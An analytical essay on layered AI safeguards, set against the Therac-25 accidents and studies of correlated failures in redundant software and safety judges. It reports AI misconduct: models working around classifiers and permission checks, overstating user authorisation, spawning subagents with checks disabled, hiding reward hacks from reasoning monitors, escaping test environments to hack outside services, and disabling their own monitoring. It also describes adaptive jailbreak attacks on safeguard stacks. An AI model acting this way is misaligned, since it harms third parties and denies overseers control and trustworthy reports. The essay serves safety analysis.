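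P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + φ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here φ is the correlation between two layers' failures. It is 0 if the layers fail independently and 1 if they fail in exactly the same cases. If each layer fails 10% of the time, both fail together 1% of the time when φ is 0, 1.9% when φ is 0.1 and 5.5% when φ is 0.5.

Shared causes of failure matter more in stacks with more layers. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that something defeats all ten layers at once, the total risk is also about 1 in 1,000, which is ten million times the figure for independent layers. No one could confirm the lower figure by testing, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave.

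### Seven alignment techniques on paper

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as people intend. They asked which of seven general conditions could defeat each technique:

1. Safety costs more than developers are willing or able to pay.
2. AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
3. Early in training, systems begin to pretend that they share human goals.
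4. AI systems collude against the people who rely on them to check one another.
5. Narrow training on bad behaviour makes a system misbehave much more widely.
6. Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
7. Systems generalise from their safety training in dangerous ways.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 |
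| AI feedback | An AI system does the rating, following written principles | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 (1 unclear) |
| Representation engineering | Engineers find and alter internal patterns linked to a behaviour | 3, 7 |
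| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1 (2 and 4 unclear) |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs and uses the results to train a stronger one | 1, 7 |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the easiest to add to current models, and they share nearly all their weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because only dangerous generalisation could defeat both. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on combining them.

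Dung and Mai reached these results by analysis rather than measurement, and they call the analysis highly exploratory. They assigned no probabilities to the conditions, so nobody can calculate φ from the table. Some entries are also debatable. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, although Dung and Mai write elsewhere in the paper that it may be prone to both. They also left out monitors and other safeguards that developers place around a finished model, the kind that later experiments measured.

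### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers had relied on the same multiplication for years. In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program separately to the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. By the mid-1980s, pairs of separately written programs controlled the wing flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg in Sweden.

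Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. (Leveson later investigated the Therac-25.) They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile, and told them not to discuss the project with each other.

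Each program first had to pass 200 random test cases. The sets differed because a common set could have removed the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random cases and compared each program's 241 results per case with those of a reference program.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. But several programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and some cases made eight programs fail. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

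Voting still helped. An average program failed on 0.07% of cases, while an average group of three failed on 0.004%, about 17 times less often. If three programs with that average failure rate had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on about

3 × 0.0007² ≈ 0.00015%

of cases. The real groups failed roughly 27 times as often. Someone who assumed independence would have been right that voting improves reliability but badly wrong about how much.

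### Inputs that are hard for everyone

In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee had published a mathematical explanation for such results: some inputs are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies their idea to AI systems that write, defend and test software. For any two layers, let f₁(x) and f₂(x) be the probabilities that they fail on a particular input x. Even if the layers fail independently on each input, the probability that both fail on a random input is

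P(both fail) = E[f₁] × E[f₂] + Cov(f₁, f₂)

E stands for the average over all inputs. The last term, the covariance, is positive when inputs that are hard for one layer tend to be hard for the other.

Suppose one input in ten is hard. Each layer fails on 55% of the hard inputs and 5% of the easy ones, so its overall failure rate is 10%. Two such layers fail together 3.25% of the time instead of 1%. For ten layers, the probability is about

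0.1 × 0.55¹⁰ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁴

or one in 4,000, compared with one in ten billion in Dung and Mai's example. The layers need no common code, supplier or power supply for this to happen.

Knight and Leveson's students provided some direct support for this explanation. On a questionnaire, they gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem they had found hardest.

By the same formula, if one layer is weak exactly where the other is strong, the covariance is negative and the two fail together less often than the product of their failure rates. Littlewood and Miller showed in 1989 that deliberately using different methods could achieve this in principle.

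Ghanem argues that AI systems make the problem worse because models from different companies may learn from much of the same public data. If so, a developer who uses one company's model to check another's would find that both miss many of the same errors. Ghanem ran no new experiment to test this.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading proponent of N-version programming, rejected Knight and Leveson's result, as did several of his former students. They argued that the students who wrote the programs for the experiment had worked too casually and tested too little, and that a more disciplined method would have removed most of the faults.

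In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates. They also found no evidence that any of those experiments had tested statistically whether programs failed independently. One UCLA study had found very few identical faults across different programs, but different faults can cause failures on the same input. Many of the faults behind Knight and Leveson's joint failures looked unrelated, and some were in entirely different parts of the programs.

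The best evidence against the critics came from a NASA project in which four universities produced 20 programs, using a method close to the one the critics favoured. The group that analysed the results, which included the critic John Kelly, also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently. An average program failed on 0.6% of cases and an average group of three on 0.02%. By the calculation above, independent failures would have given about 0.01%, so the groups failed roughly twice as often as independence predicts. This excess is much smaller than in the 1986 experiment, which suggests that engineers cannot correct for correlation with a standard factor.

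*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a paper on the NASA experiment, contrasts software with hardware. Duplicate hardware parts can wear out independently, so redundancy can make a machine much more reliable. Software doesn't wear out, and the benefit of a second program depends on whether its design faults make it fail on different inputs from the first.

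### The same task for AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave Knight and Leveson's specification to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. They combined five agents, 23 language models and three programming languages into 69 set-ups. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed a 200-case entry test, and 27 of those completed a million cases without a failure.

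Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the specification's conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points are almost in a line, a much smaller circle can contain them.

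Programs from different agents and in all three languages contained this mistake. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same cases. Using another language therefore did little to remove a misunderstanding of the problem.

Ron and colleagues are more optimistic about voting than these figures might suggest. They tested all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But one program caused more than half of all the individual failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173, so much of the benefit came from outvoting that program. The worst groups still failed on 419 cases, because at least two of their three programs were wrong on each one.

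In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a majority vote among five AI-written programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, less than half the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. The choice of models affected the improvement much more than the choice of programming language or instructions.

### Rules and judges around AI agents

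AI agents can delete files or publish passwords, so developers often add gates, which check each action an agent proposes before the computer carries it out. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often different gates missed the same dangerous actions.

Yang tested five gates, consisting of one rule layer and four language models acting as judges. The rule layer compared the text of an action with 174 fixed patterns. Each judge read the action, rated its risks and gave a verdict. Three judges were versions of Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus), and Yang's records list the fourth as GPT-5.5. All five gates assessed the same 1,119 actions, 560 of which were labeled as actions that a gate should block.

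Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of these 560 actions. Both missed the same 29 actions, or 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The rule layer alone missed 13.4%. Both it and Opus missed seven actions, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

To compare stacks, Yang calculated how many independent layers would give the same result:

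n = ln(P) / ln(g)

P is the proportion of dangerous actions that every layer missed, and g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. For Haiku and Opus,

n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) ≈ 1.3

so the second judge added about a third of what an independent layer would have added. For the rule layer and Opus, n is about 2.1. A stack can score slightly above 1 even if its layers overlap as much as possible, because their miss rates may differ. Yang therefore reported this minimum for each stack.

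The results depend partly on how one counts a "review" verdict, which passes the action to a human. The percentages above count it as a catch, while the table counts it as a miss, which would be appropriate if no human were available.

| Stack | Dangerous actions missed by every layer, out of 560 | Equivalent layers | Minimum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus and Sonnet | 53 | 1.22 | 1.15 |
| Haiku and Opus | 35 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
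| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 32 | 1.44 | 1.17 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and Haiku | 14 | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 2.09 | 1.06 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

Any two judges were worth about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rule layer with one judge was worth about 1.9 to 2.1. All four judges together let through more dangerous actions than the rule layer paired with any one judge. The figure for all five gates is very rough because it rests on only two missed actions.

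Yang also paired GPT-5.5 with a judge from another company, a DeepSeek model, on part of the data, but together they were worth only 1.26 layers. This fits Ghanem's argument about shared training data but doesn't prove it, since some actions may be hard for any language model to assess. Yang estimated that this difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on the measure used.

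AECL faced a similar choice on the Therac-25 between another software check on the turntable and an independent potentiometer. But the rule layer is a weaker safeguard than the potentiometer because it checks only the text of an action, which an attacker can rewrite.

### What an extra layer adds

Yang also measured how much each gate added to a stack of three judges. Across the four possible sets of three judges, the rule layer caught a total of 86 dangerous actions that the three had missed, while the fourth judge caught 22. If "review" counts as a catch, the totals fall to 31 and 21.

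Making a layer more accurate does not always help the stack. Yang added patterns for cloud computing to the rule layer, which cut its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the stacks with three judges caught nothing new. Almost every action that the new patterns caught had already been caught by all four judges.

How "review" verdicts are counted matters most for GPT-5.5, which gave that verdict for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if a human caught all 47 and 9.8% if nobody reviewed them. A developer who counts "review" verdicts as catches is therefore adding a human reviewer as another layer, and Yang did not measure how often that reviewer fails.

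### How far Yang's result reaches

Yang found no correlation between the rule layer and the judges but did not establish that they were independent. Before collecting the new verdicts from the Claude judges, Yang set limits on how far a pair could depart from independence, but the data were too imprecise to show that any pair met the main limit. Tests with a fixed version of each Claude model showed a similar difference between rules and judges, so the general pattern does not seem to depend on one collection of verdicts.

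The rule layer also had an advantage on two of the three sets of actions, because its developers had tuned it on one and patched it after finding gaps with the other. It missed only about 6% of the dangerous actions in each. In the third set, which covered less familiar areas such as cloud services and network settings, it missed 53%. At that rate, adding the rule layer to another layer would only about halve the number of missed actions if the two failed independently. On this set, pairs that included the rule layer did better than pairs of judges in only one of 12 comparisons.

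All three sets came from the project that built the rule layer, and Yang wrote the earlier reports on that project. When Yang tried a set from another team, every gate missed most of the dangerous commands. On that set, the failures of the paired rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

Nobody was trying to defeat the gates in these tests. An attacker who knew the patterns could write a dangerous action that matches none of them, and could look for wording that also misleads a judge. Yang's figures therefore apply to dangerous actions like those in the data. A stack as effective as two layers against those actions might be much less effective against someone who studies its weaknesses.

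### A seven-member stack under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a stack against an automated attacker that knew about the defences and adapted to them. They protected two small open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and the more strongly aligned Llama-2-7b-chat. The stack had seven members:

- two filters that examined the wording of a request
- two probes that read the model's internal activity
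- a guard model that classified requests and answers as safe or harmful
- an added instruction that encouraged the model to refuse harmful requests
- a method that compared the model's answers to several altered copies of a request

The attacker tried to get harmful answers to 100 requests in each of three runs, for 300 attempts per set-up. The table gives the percentage that succeeded.

| Set-up | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7b-chat |
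|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 74% | 14.7% |
| Guard model alone | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| All seven members, predicted | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| All seven members, measured | 2.3% | 0% |
| Six members without the guard model, predicted | 47.3% | 1.3% |
| Six members without the guard model, measured | 57.3% | 6.3% |
| Best single member of those six | 64.7% | 5.3% |

The most impressive result is that none of the 300 attempts on Llama-2 succeeded. By the rule of three, this is consistent with a true breach rate of up to about 1%, and even that limit is somewhat too low because the attacker used the same 100 requests in every run. The guard model alone let through only four attempts (1.3%), so the experiment gives little evidence that the other six members added any protection on Llama-2.

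Without the guard model, the Llama-2 stack let through 6.3%, slightly more than its best single member did alone. On Vicuna, the six members together had a breach rate of 57.3%, compared with 64.7% for the best of them alone. Multiplying their separate breach rates would have given about 14%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed made their predictions by attacking each member separately and counting the requests on which every member failed, rather than by multiplying failure rates. This method already allows for members failing on the same requests, but the real stacks without the guard model still did worse than predicted. They attribute this to interactions between members. Some members change the request or the model's instructions, which affects what the others have to handle, and testing each member alone cannot show this.

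Chance probably explains part of the gap too. The attacker did not succeed on the same requests in every run, so a request could drop out of the prediction because the attacker happened to fail once against one member. The results for the two wording filters show how large this effect can be. Neither filter blocked any of the attacker's final requests in the main test on Vicuna, so they had little opportunity to interact, yet the predicted rate for the pair was 65% and the measured rate was 72%. The gap for the six-member stack was only slightly larger, at ten percentage points.

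The members' failures were clearly correlated. On Vicuna, φ was between 0.49 and 0.65 for pairs without the guard model. But two separate runs against the unprotected model gave an average φ of 0.62, so no pair's failures were clearly more correlated than those from repeating the same attack. Differences in how hard it was to get a harmful answer to each request accounted for 71% of the correlation within the pairs without the guard model, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation.

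### What seven layers cost, and which one mattered

Calling the stack a seven-layer defence greatly overstates its protection, because several members blocked almost nothing. In a further test on Vicuna, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every member the same 800 attack prompts. One filter and one probe blocked none of them, the other filter blocked seven, and the other probe blocked 30.

A high number of blocks can also be misleading. On Llama-2, one probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but barely changed the number of harmful answers, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

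The full stack also refused most harmless requests. Vicuna refused 8 of 100 with no safeguards and 83 with all seven members. Llama-2 refused half of the same requests by itself and all of them inside the stack, along with all 400 in a second set. The Llama-2 stack had no breaches, but it also answered none of the harmless requests, so its record doesn't show that it could tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

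Most of the protection came from the guard model, and its effectiveness depended on the type of attack. A different kind of attack on Vicuna got past the guard model in 19% of attempts instead of 3%, using about a thirtieth of the computation. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested only single-message attacks on two small models, so the percentages may not apply to current commercial systems.

The guard model almost completely hid the weakness of the other members. With all seven members in place, Vicuna gave harmful answers in 2.3% of attempts, and a developer who saw only that figure might have concluded that every layer was working. Alotaibi and Ahmed exposed this masking, which also occurred on the Therac-20, by removing the guard model and attacking the rest of the stack.

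## Records from deployed AI systems set against the Therac-25

Developers of large AI models often describe their safeguards as layers. In December 2025 OpenAI announced that it would reduce risk with a "layered safety stack", as Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, a Bloomberg news brief. The Therac-25 is a useful warning about such stacks only to the extent that they share the features that made it dangerous. Five conditions held for the Therac machines:

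1. The inner component, the treatment program, had faults that nobody knew about.
2. On the Therac-20, an outer layer absorbed the effects of at least one fault.
3. Nobody treated that layer's trips as evidence about the program.
4. AECL reused the code on a machine without the layer.
5. On the new machine, no independent safeguard stopped the beam in time.

World Health Expo's *The deadly case of the Therac-25* presents the accidents as a warning for medical AI. Detailed comparisons with the safeguards around general-purpose AI models are hard to find, so each condition needs checking against what is known about those models. Most of the records come from the companies that sell the models, which decide what to publish.

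### How developers stack and test their safeguards

In an AI system, the inner component is the trained model, mainly a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer puts further safeguards around it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists model training, safeguards that act while the model answers, monitoring and account enforcement after launch, and restricted access for vetted users. Other large developers use similar layers. The last column of the table is based on where each safeguard runs.

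| Layer | How it works | If someone runs the weights elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests | Stays, but further training can weaken it |
| Filters | A separate program checks requests or answers and blocks some of them | Lost |
| Monitoring | The developer looks for misuse and closes accounts | Lost |
| Restricted access | Only vetted users get the riskiest abilities | Lost |
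| Containment | The computer limits which files and networks an AI agent can reach | Depends on the new user |

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, which *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes as separate AI systems that detect possible misuse and prevent the main model from responding. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a competing model on Fable's answers. When a classifier detects such a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead, and the user receives a notice.

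Developers also test models with some layers removed, an experiment that nobody made on the Therac-20. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a long report on the tests before release, covers three versions of one model:

| Version | Training to refuse harmful requests | Biology and cybersecurity classifiers | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Helpful-only" | No | No | Testers |
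| Mythos 5.1 | Yes | Relaxed for some users | Vetted people and organisations |
| Fable 5.1 | Yes | Yes | General public |

Comparing the helpful-only version with Mythos gives an idea of what the training adds, and comparing Mythos with Fable does the same for the classifiers. But the system card describes Mythos inconsistently, with "more permissive safeguards" in its summary and no safeguards in its section on evaluations. This matters because any filter left on during a test would lower the estimate of p, the probability that the model itself does something dangerous.

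Testing a model without safeguards can show whether its lack of ability also protects people. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the helpful-only version fell well below the ability needed to run a harmful influence campaign by itself, and that the fully trained model refused the same tasks. If every safeguard failed, the lack of ability would still protect people, but the refusals would not. The helpful-only version of the newer Mythos 5.1 did reach the range that Anthropic associates with higher risk, although Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the campaign targeted simulated people.

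### Expected faults and unknown ones

One objection to the comparison is that AI developers expect faults and measure them. AECL's 1983 fault tree left out programming errors, whereas Anthropic publishes a count of its models' misbehaviour. When Anthropic staff used Mythos 5.1, monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it launched subagents (other AI agents that work for it) with their permission checks disabled. Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the model outputs it monitored, and judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

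This is much better evidence than AECL had, and it weakens the analogy. But a rate of 0.01% would still allow up to 1,000 cases in ten million completions, and it includes only behaviour that the monitoring recognised. A developer can also know roughly how often a model misbehaves without knowing which inputs cause it. AECL could correct part of the Tyler fault by moving a single instruction, but correcting a model's behaviour usually requires further training, which can change other behaviour too. Mythos 5.1, for example, cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 but was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints.

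Developers can also miss a weakness because nobody has thought to test for it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, gives the example of Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model. It turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, the working a model produces before its answer. Developers read this working for signs of misbehaviour, so a model that can control it may be harder to monitor. According to Cheng, nobody knew about this ability when Google released the model because no test for it existed yet.

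The example shows that a deployed model can have a property that undermines one of its safeguards without its developer knowing, although the ability to control written reasoning is not itself a fault and a model may never use it to hide anything. The condition about unknown faults therefore holds in a weaker form for AI. Developers know that their models have faults and can estimate how common some are, but they cannot list them all.

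### What the outer layers absorb

The Mythos 5.1 system card contains a small but fairly close parallel to the Therac-20's protective circuits. In tests with single harmful requests, the model gave undesirable answers somewhat more often than recent Claude models. When Anthropic tested the model on claude.ai, its chat service, the safety instructions that the service adds to each conversation improved the model's handling of such requests, so an outer layer partly made up for a weakness in the model.

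The parallel fails in one important respect, because Anthropic tested the model with and without the instructions and published the comparison. But those instructions are part of the chat service, claude.ai. A company that builds its own product on the same model normally writes its own instructions, so it could learn little about how that product would behave from good results on claude.ai.

The classifiers on Fable 5 block far more than the circuits in Chicago did. Anthropic found that they kept the model from making any progress on the company's cyberattack tests when testers did not try to evade them. Mythos 5 has the same weights, and Anthropic calls its cybersecurity abilities the strongest of any model in the world. These abilities are not a masked fault like the malfunction the circuits stopped in Chicago, because a model that breaks into a computer system on request is doing what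 it was asked to do, and security teams use the ability to find weaknesses in their own systems.

The difference affects how a developer should respond. AECL needed to remove the editing fault, which had no use. Anthropic wants to keep the hacking ability for defenders, so it cannot solve the problem by repairing the model and needs a permanent outer layer. In both cases, though, losing the outer layer means that a danger that almost never reached the public before now can.

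### Reading the trips and losing the warning signs

Fable 5's classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Many of these trips were false alarms, because Anthropic had deliberately made the classifiers cautious. Suppose one session in 10,000 involves a real attempt at serious misuse, the classifiers catch every attempt, and they trigger in 5% of all sessions. Then

0.0001 / 0.05 = 0.002

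so only one trip in 500 is a response to real misuse. A raw count of trips would therefore say little about the danger, and someone has to look at individual cases. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, partly so that it can study new attacks and reduce false alarms.

There is also evidence that developers revise their views in response to warning signs. In 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The Mythos 5.1 system card attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. By contrast, AECL responded to the injury at Hamilton by telling customers that the Therac-25 had become at least 100,000 times safer. On this condition, the published AI records look considerably better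 than AECL's.

A more serious problem arises when training removes the warning signs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or "reward hack", earns a high score without properly doing the task, for example by exploiting a mistake in the grading program. If a penalty also applies to the reasoning, the model can avoid it either by giving up shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

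Cheng quotes the measurements from Google's safety report. During the run, the frequency of terms related to hacking fell by 61%, while features of the model's solutions that Google associates with reward hacking rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

The percentages measure different things, so it helps to convert them into numbers of shortcuts. Assume that the 26% rise reflects an equal rise in the number of shortcuts, and start with 100 of them:

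| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Silent | 11 | 46 |

On this assumption, silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while the number of shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only a tenth. A developer who monitored the model by counting suspicious words would have seen a 61% improvement even as the behaviour became more common.

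There is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in hacking-related language. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the penalty, the amount of such language stayed roughly constant. But the affected run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the numbers do not describe Gemini 4 Argon. Google cited the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

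The Therac-20's fuses kept blowing whether or not anyone understood why. Google's case is more like AECL's decision to let operators copy the treatment-room values with the return key, which made "verified" on the console mean much less. Reasoning that a developer has trained to look clean is weaker evidence for the same reason. Even without such training, clean reasoning may be hard to interpret. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

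### Releases that change the safeguards

A BTW Media article on the Therac-25's software argues that AECL's mistake was carrying over assumptions from a system with independent hardware protection, rather than reusing code in itself.

AI companies now routinely offer one model with different sets of safeguards. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two releases from November 2026 as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz's commentary on the system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), also describes Mythos's more permissive safeguards as the only difference between them.

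Google similarly offered Gemini 4 Argon first to a select group of trusted cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*.

These releases literally meet the fourth condition, since the same component runs without a layer that protects the public elsewhere. They differ from AECL's reuse in three ways that matter for safety. The companies remove the layer on purpose and tell customers about it, they test the model with fewer safeguards, and they replace the missing layer with vetting of users. Vetting makes sense against deliberate misuse, though it would have been useless against a software fault that any honest operator could trigger.

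Vetting protects less against the model's own mistakes. A trustworthy security team can still give an agent an ambiguous instruction, and the agent may then do something nobody on the team intended. A classifier that looks for dangerous actions might have stopped it, even though Anthropic built the classifier to stop bad actors.

Every change to the safeguard layers also creates a different system that needs its own evidence of safety. For its biology programme, Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5's biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the ones for cybersecurity, while its cybersecurity partners received the reverse. Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, a code-scanning product available to every customer on Anthropic's enterprise plan. Its narrow purpose and human review of its suggested patches limit what the model can do there. A clean record in one of these settings would be little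 evidence of safety in the others, for the same reason that the Therac-20's record was little evidence that the Therac-25 was safe.

Safeguards can also come before release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic at first considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this kind and limited it to a handful of organisations. The company released the public version less than three months later, after developing new classifiers. AECL, by contrast, sold the Therac-25 first and added most of its hardware protection after the accidents. Three months is a short time to test a safeguard, but Anthropic at least made the public release depend on having one.

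Downloadable weights are the closest match to AECL's reuse. Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can run it on their own computers, without the filters and monitoring that run on the developer's computers. Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment suggests how large the effect can be. Their attacker succeeded about 30 times as often against Vicuna with no safeguards as with all seven. It succeeded much less often against an unprotected Llama-2, the more strongly aligned model, so a downloaded model keeps some protection if its training was good.

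But users can also train a downloaded model further to remove its tendency to refuse. Goedecke writes in a blog post that many open models are almost as good as the leading companies' models, and that people fine-tune some of them to be even less safe. The post gives no figures, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Once people have copied the weights, the developer cannot recall them or add a new filter to every copy, whereas AECL had only eleven Therac-25s to repair and knew where they were.

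Even if a developer keeps a model's weights private, distillation could copy some of its abilities into another model that lacks its outer safeguards. Anthropic reports large-scale attempts to distill Claude and warns that others could release the resulting models without appropriate safeguards. Its classifiers look for distillation partly for this reason. If they failed, Anthropic might not find out that someone had copied part of what Claude had learned.

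### What stands behind the outer layer

To learn how dangerous a model is by itself, a developer has to switch off some of its safeguards, which leaves the test environment as the last layer of protection. That layer failed at OpenAI in July 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments at least three times in three weeks, after the company had deliberately lowered their safeguards.

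Lowering the safeguards was a reasonable way to measure the models' abilities. A physicist could in principle have tested a Therac-20 with its protective circuits disconnected, using a tank of water in place of a patient, and a failed test would have harmed nobody. An AI agent that escapes its test environment can reach other people's computers, so the same experiment is riskier and needs a containment layer that does not depend on the safeguards under test.

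OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the incident. As of 18 August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. In September a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes what changed. OpenAI's most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

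Continual testing addresses the problem at Białystok, where a broken diode had disabled an interlock and nobody knew. In Rasmussen's terms, it shortens the time a hidden fault lasts. Suppose changes to OpenAI's computers open a gap in the containment four times a year. A gap would exist roughly 30% of the time if each took a month on average to find, but only about 1% of the time if each took a day.

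The benefit depends on the tests finding the gaps that matter. OpenAI's strongest models are probably well suited to this testing, because a less capable tester could overlook a way out that the contained model would find. But a tester and a contained model from the same company may have learned from similar data and miss the same gaps, which the next model could find. Human testers and simple automatic checks of the network settings would help catch those gaps.

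The 35-second limit is harder to judge. At Tyler, even the Therac-25's 0.3-second shutoff was too slow to save the patients. An agent that needs hours to break into another company's network would do little more in 35 seconds, but one that has already found a password could copy or delete files in that time. The limit also runs only from the order to halt, so someone or something must notice the problem first. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

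*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, argues that if classifiers miss a dangerous biology request from an outsider, the main remaining protection is that hardly anyone wants to create or use deadly pathogens. That may be true, but no developer can strengthen a protection that depends on what people want. The argument also gives little weight to the model's own training and to account monitoring, although neither provides an independent, physical barrier as a beam-blocking circuit does.

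AI companies face more outside scrutiny than AECL did before the accidents. Anthropic uses external evaluators, some of whom test a version of the model without its training against harmful answers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out the company's practices for models covered by the EU's AI Act. OpenAI also has an older framework that may go beyond what the law requires. Such scrutiny cannot stop a dangerous output, but it makes it harder for a company to keep relying on a safeguard that nobody else has examined.

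### Attackers, learned filters and simple conditions

Another objection is that attackers look for whatever still works against the safeguards and share it, so past failure rates may be a weaker guide to future ones than they were for the Therac-25. Nobody was trying to trigger that machine's faults. They occurred whenever an operator happened to type in a certain way, so their past frequency was at least some guide to the future.

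This objection is sound, and it makes a clean record even less informative. Anthropic offered outside testers rewards for breaking Fable 5's classifiers, and in more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a success are consistent with a rate as high as one success in about 330 hours. That limit applies only to testers of similar skill using similar methods. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak within a brief initial period. Anthropic accepts that preventing all such jailbreaks is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

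Unlike the Therac-25, an AI model may also act against its own safeguards. Anthropic reports that monitoring of Opus 5 inside the company caught occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions. A more capable model could therefore raise q in the earlier formula for harm, p × q, where q is the probability that the outer layer misses a dangerous action, even if nobody changed that layer. Engineers can test an interlock once because they can assume the machine behind it will not learn how it works, but AI developers have to repeat the test with each new model.

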